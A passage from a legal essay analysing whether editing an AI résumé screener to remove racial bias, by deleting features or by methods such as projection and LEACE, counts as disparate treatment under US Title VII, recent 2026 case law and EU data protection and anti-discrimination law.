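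Deleting the club feature is riskier. Club membership is not race, and the edit changes the club's weight from 0.4 to 0, much as New Haven considered changing the weights of its exams. The employer's best answer is that removing the club feature also improves the predictions, which is evidence the city lacked. An employer that deleted the feature for this reason has a race-neutral explanation, but one that tried many deletions and kept whichever selected the most Black candidates does not, even if it ends up with the same model.

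The employer also has to be consistent. An employer that deletes the race feature from models that favor white names, but keeps it in models that favor Black names, is deciding based on which race benefits. That undermines any claim that it wanted a model blind to race.

Once a company has found a feature that rewards white-sounding names, leaving the model alone gives it no advantage on the question of intent, because continuing to use the model is then a choice too. Companies may be tempted to leave a biased model alone because a disparate treatment plaintiff must show a discriminatory intent or motive. Perhaps nobody intended the original bias, while engineers who edit the model act deliberately and leave records.

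### A correction that depends on the applicant's group

Suppose a Black candidate and a white candidate have different names but the same qualification (0.8) and club involvement (0.5). The table gives their scores, with deleted features set to 0.

| Edit | Black candidate | White candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Name feature deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name and club features deleted | 0.80 | 0.80 |
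| Orthogonal projection | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| LEACE | 1.75 | 0.85 |

If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 1.0, the unedited screener selects only the white candidate and the LEACE version selects only the Black candidate. The white candidate rejected by the LEACE version could show that the same résumé with a different name would have earned an interview, which is strong evidence of disparate treatment.

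LEACE also reproduces two practices that the score-adjustment ban covers. The first is using different cutoffs. LEACE selects the same candidates as an employer who kept the unedited scores but required more than 0.25 from Black candidates and more than 1.75 from white candidates. The second is race norming, which ranks candidates by their percentile within their own group. LEACE produces the same ranking because the unedited scores have the same spread in both groups, so a candidate's percentile depends only on their distance from their group's average, which LEACE preserves. The Black candidate in the table is at the 82nd percentile of Black candidates, and the white candidate is at the 54th percentile of white candidates.

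The resemblance comes from the goal of zero total effect. If the score rewards qualifications that race has affected, an edit can reach that goal only by favoring Black candidates elsewhere in the score. Plain ablation removes an effect of race without adding an opposite one.

Oracle LEACE, the variant that uses each candidate's recorded race, would be the clearest violation. In the hiring example, ordinary LEACE gives every candidate the same score as Oracle LEACE, because the name always reveals race. The ordinary LEACE formula puts a weight of −0.9 on perceived race. An employer that guesses race from a name and acts on the guess is still acting because of race, even if it recorded nobody's race and applied one formula to everyone.

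Projection is harder to classify. A name-swap test would barely detect it, because projection works mainly by penalizing club membership and giving qualification less weight. A plaintiff would have to prove that the employer used club membership as a substitute for race. The best evidence would be that engineers fitted the penalty to racial labels to equalize the groups.

*Ricci*'s exception probably would not apply to LEACE. LEACE predicts performance less well than the screener without the name and club features, so it is not an equally valid alternative. The Court also said that banding was unavailable to New Haven "as a matter of law" because the score-adjustment ban prohibited it. By the same reasoning, a Black plaintiff probably could not demand LEACE as a less discriminatory alternative.

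### The case for race-aware design

Several legal scholars argue that the law leaves designers considerable freedom. In a 2022 article, Pauline Kim objected to treating all race-aware design as affirmative action. Designers choose what a model predicts, which data it learns from and which features it uses, and Kim argued that no set of these choices is a neutral default that applicants are entitled to. Checking the choices for racial bias and revising them does not necessarily treat anyone differently because of race.

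Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that the law does not forbid every use of racial classifications inside an algorithm. A fact may predict well for one group and badly for another. If frequent job changes predicted poor performance among white employees but not among Black employees, a model could use race to decide whether to count job changes, without assuming that either group performs worse. Jason Bent defended some race-conscious designs the same year as voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court had allowed limited use of voluntary affirmative action by private employers in 1979 and by public employers in 1987.

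Kim's argument is strong for labels used in development and for plain ablation. It gives little support to LEACE, because even if no version of a model is the neutral one, LEACE still gives two candidates with the same record different scores. Hellman's argument could support a group-dependent correction that made the scores more accurate, for instance if a biased measure understated Black candidates' qualifications. But section 2000e-2(l) contains no exception for accuracy. Bent's argument is harder to sustain because both Supreme Court decisions came before the 1991 ban. The Office of Legal Counsel also suggests that later rulings may have undermined those decisions, and says that race-based decisions are permissible at most to remedy specific instances of past discrimination.

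### The case against neutral measures with a racial aim

The June 2026 opinion also covers edits that treat everyone the same. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, and its victims are members of the group whose numbers it reduces. On this view, an employer that deletes the club feature to raise the share of Black candidates has discriminated against white candidates.

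There is a good argument for this position. If an employer dropped a job requirement because too many Black candidates met it, courts would call that discrimination, even though the new rule applied to everyone. Title VII protects white candidates in the same terms, so dropping a requirement because too many white candidates met it should count as discrimination too.

But the opinion's legal support is limited. It cites *Callais*, which concerned government decisions about voting districts, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither settles what a private employer may do under Title VII. The statute also makes an employer liable for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact. An employer that adopts the alternative to comply acts because of a racial disparity, and if that purpose alone made the action unlawful, the employer would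 break the law either way. In *Ricci*, the Court declined to hold that avoiding disparate impact can never justify race-based action, because Congress had prohibited both disparate treatment and disparate impact and the Court had to give effect to both provisions.

A narrower version of the opinion's position, which is easier to defend, would distinguish an employer that wants a particular racial mix from one that removes an unjustified barrier after noticing whom it excludes. Under this version, deleting the name feature would be lawful, but the lawfulness of deleting the club feature would depend on the employer's reasons. The employer's records would be important evidence of those reasons. A note that the club does not predict performance would help the defense, and a target for the share of Black candidates would help the plaintiff.

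### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral measures that allegedly have a racial aim. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a parents' group's suit against the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, over its admissions policy for selective programs at four middle schools. The parents say the policy discriminates against Asian American students.

The county holds a lottery among students who score at or above the 85th percentile on a standardized test, but it calculates the percentiles among students at schools with similar poverty levels. According to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026), the parents' request for the Court to take the case, students at the schools with the least poverty needed to reach the district-wide 93rd percentile on the math test, while those at the schools with the most poverty needed to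 reach the 60th. Asian American students are concentrated in low-poverty schools. The method resembles race norming, but it groups students by school poverty instead of race.

The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian Americans made up a larger share of the students admitted than of the applicants. Roper and colleagues object that this rule allows racial balancing by proxy, since a district that hits a racial target exactly can cite that result in its defense. The federal appeals courts based in Boston and Richmond require plaintiffs to show that the affected group fell below a benchmark such as its share of applicants, while those in New York and Philadelphia do not.

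In *Brief in Opposition*, the school board's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), reply that the county adopted the lottery because the pandemic had made its in-person exam impossible. They say the parents' evidence of a racial purpose concerns an earlier admissions policy, which different officials adopted for different reasons. The trial judge found no plausible claim of discriminatory intent behind the lottery. A ruling for the parents could revive the suit (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026), but they would still have to overcome that finding.

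According to the docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court will decide only whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as discriminatory must show that the targeted group suffered an overall disparate impact relative to its share of the applicants. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the board's on January 19, 2027. A decision is expected by the end of June, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*.

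Suppose a public employer uses the edited screeners from the hiring example with the cutoff of 1.0, and half of its applicants are white. White candidates make up 66 percent of those selected when the name and club features are deleted, and 50 percent with LEACE. If plaintiffs must show that their group fell below its share of applicants, white candidates could not challenge either edit as a neutral policy with a racial purpose, even if the employer's emails contained evidence of that purpose. They could still argue that LEACE isn't neutral. If the Court sides with the parents, white candidates would not need to show a group-wide loss before a court considered evidence of the employer's purpose.

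The case arises under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which binds public employers but not private ones. Title VII already lets individuals sue private employers for intentional discrimination without showing that their group did worse overall, so the Court's answer itself would change little for those employers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could still affect how disparate impact works in employment. That effect would probably come from the Court's reasoning. If the Court wrote that choosing a neutral policy for its racial effect is always discrimination, plaintiffs would quote that against employers who delete features like the club. Deleting the name feature would remain easier to defend, because the purpose of that edit is to stop using race.

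### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the European Union, engineers face an earlier obstacle, because data protection law generally forbids them to process data on racial or ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, when such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

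The condition about synthetic data could matter for ablation. Karvonen and Marks built their edit with synthetic texts alone, so a developer might struggle to justify using real applicants' data for that step. Using real data to check whether the edit works on real applicants would be easier to justify.

A 2026 amendment in the Digital Omnibus package moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI. An employer can therefore use it, under similar conditions, to test an edited model on its own applicants. The exception matters more for race than for gender, because EU law does not class a person's sex as specially protected data.

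Permission to use the data does not extend to treating applicants differently. Under the Race Equality Directive, treating someone less favorably because of racial or ethnic origin is direct discrimination, and a legitimate aim does not generally excuse it. The directive lets member states allow measures that compensate for disadvantage. But in *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's highest court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. The points that LEACE adds automatically would be hard to defend under that reasoning. Oracle LEACE would also conflict with the duty to delete the data, because it needs the candidate's race to score each résumé.
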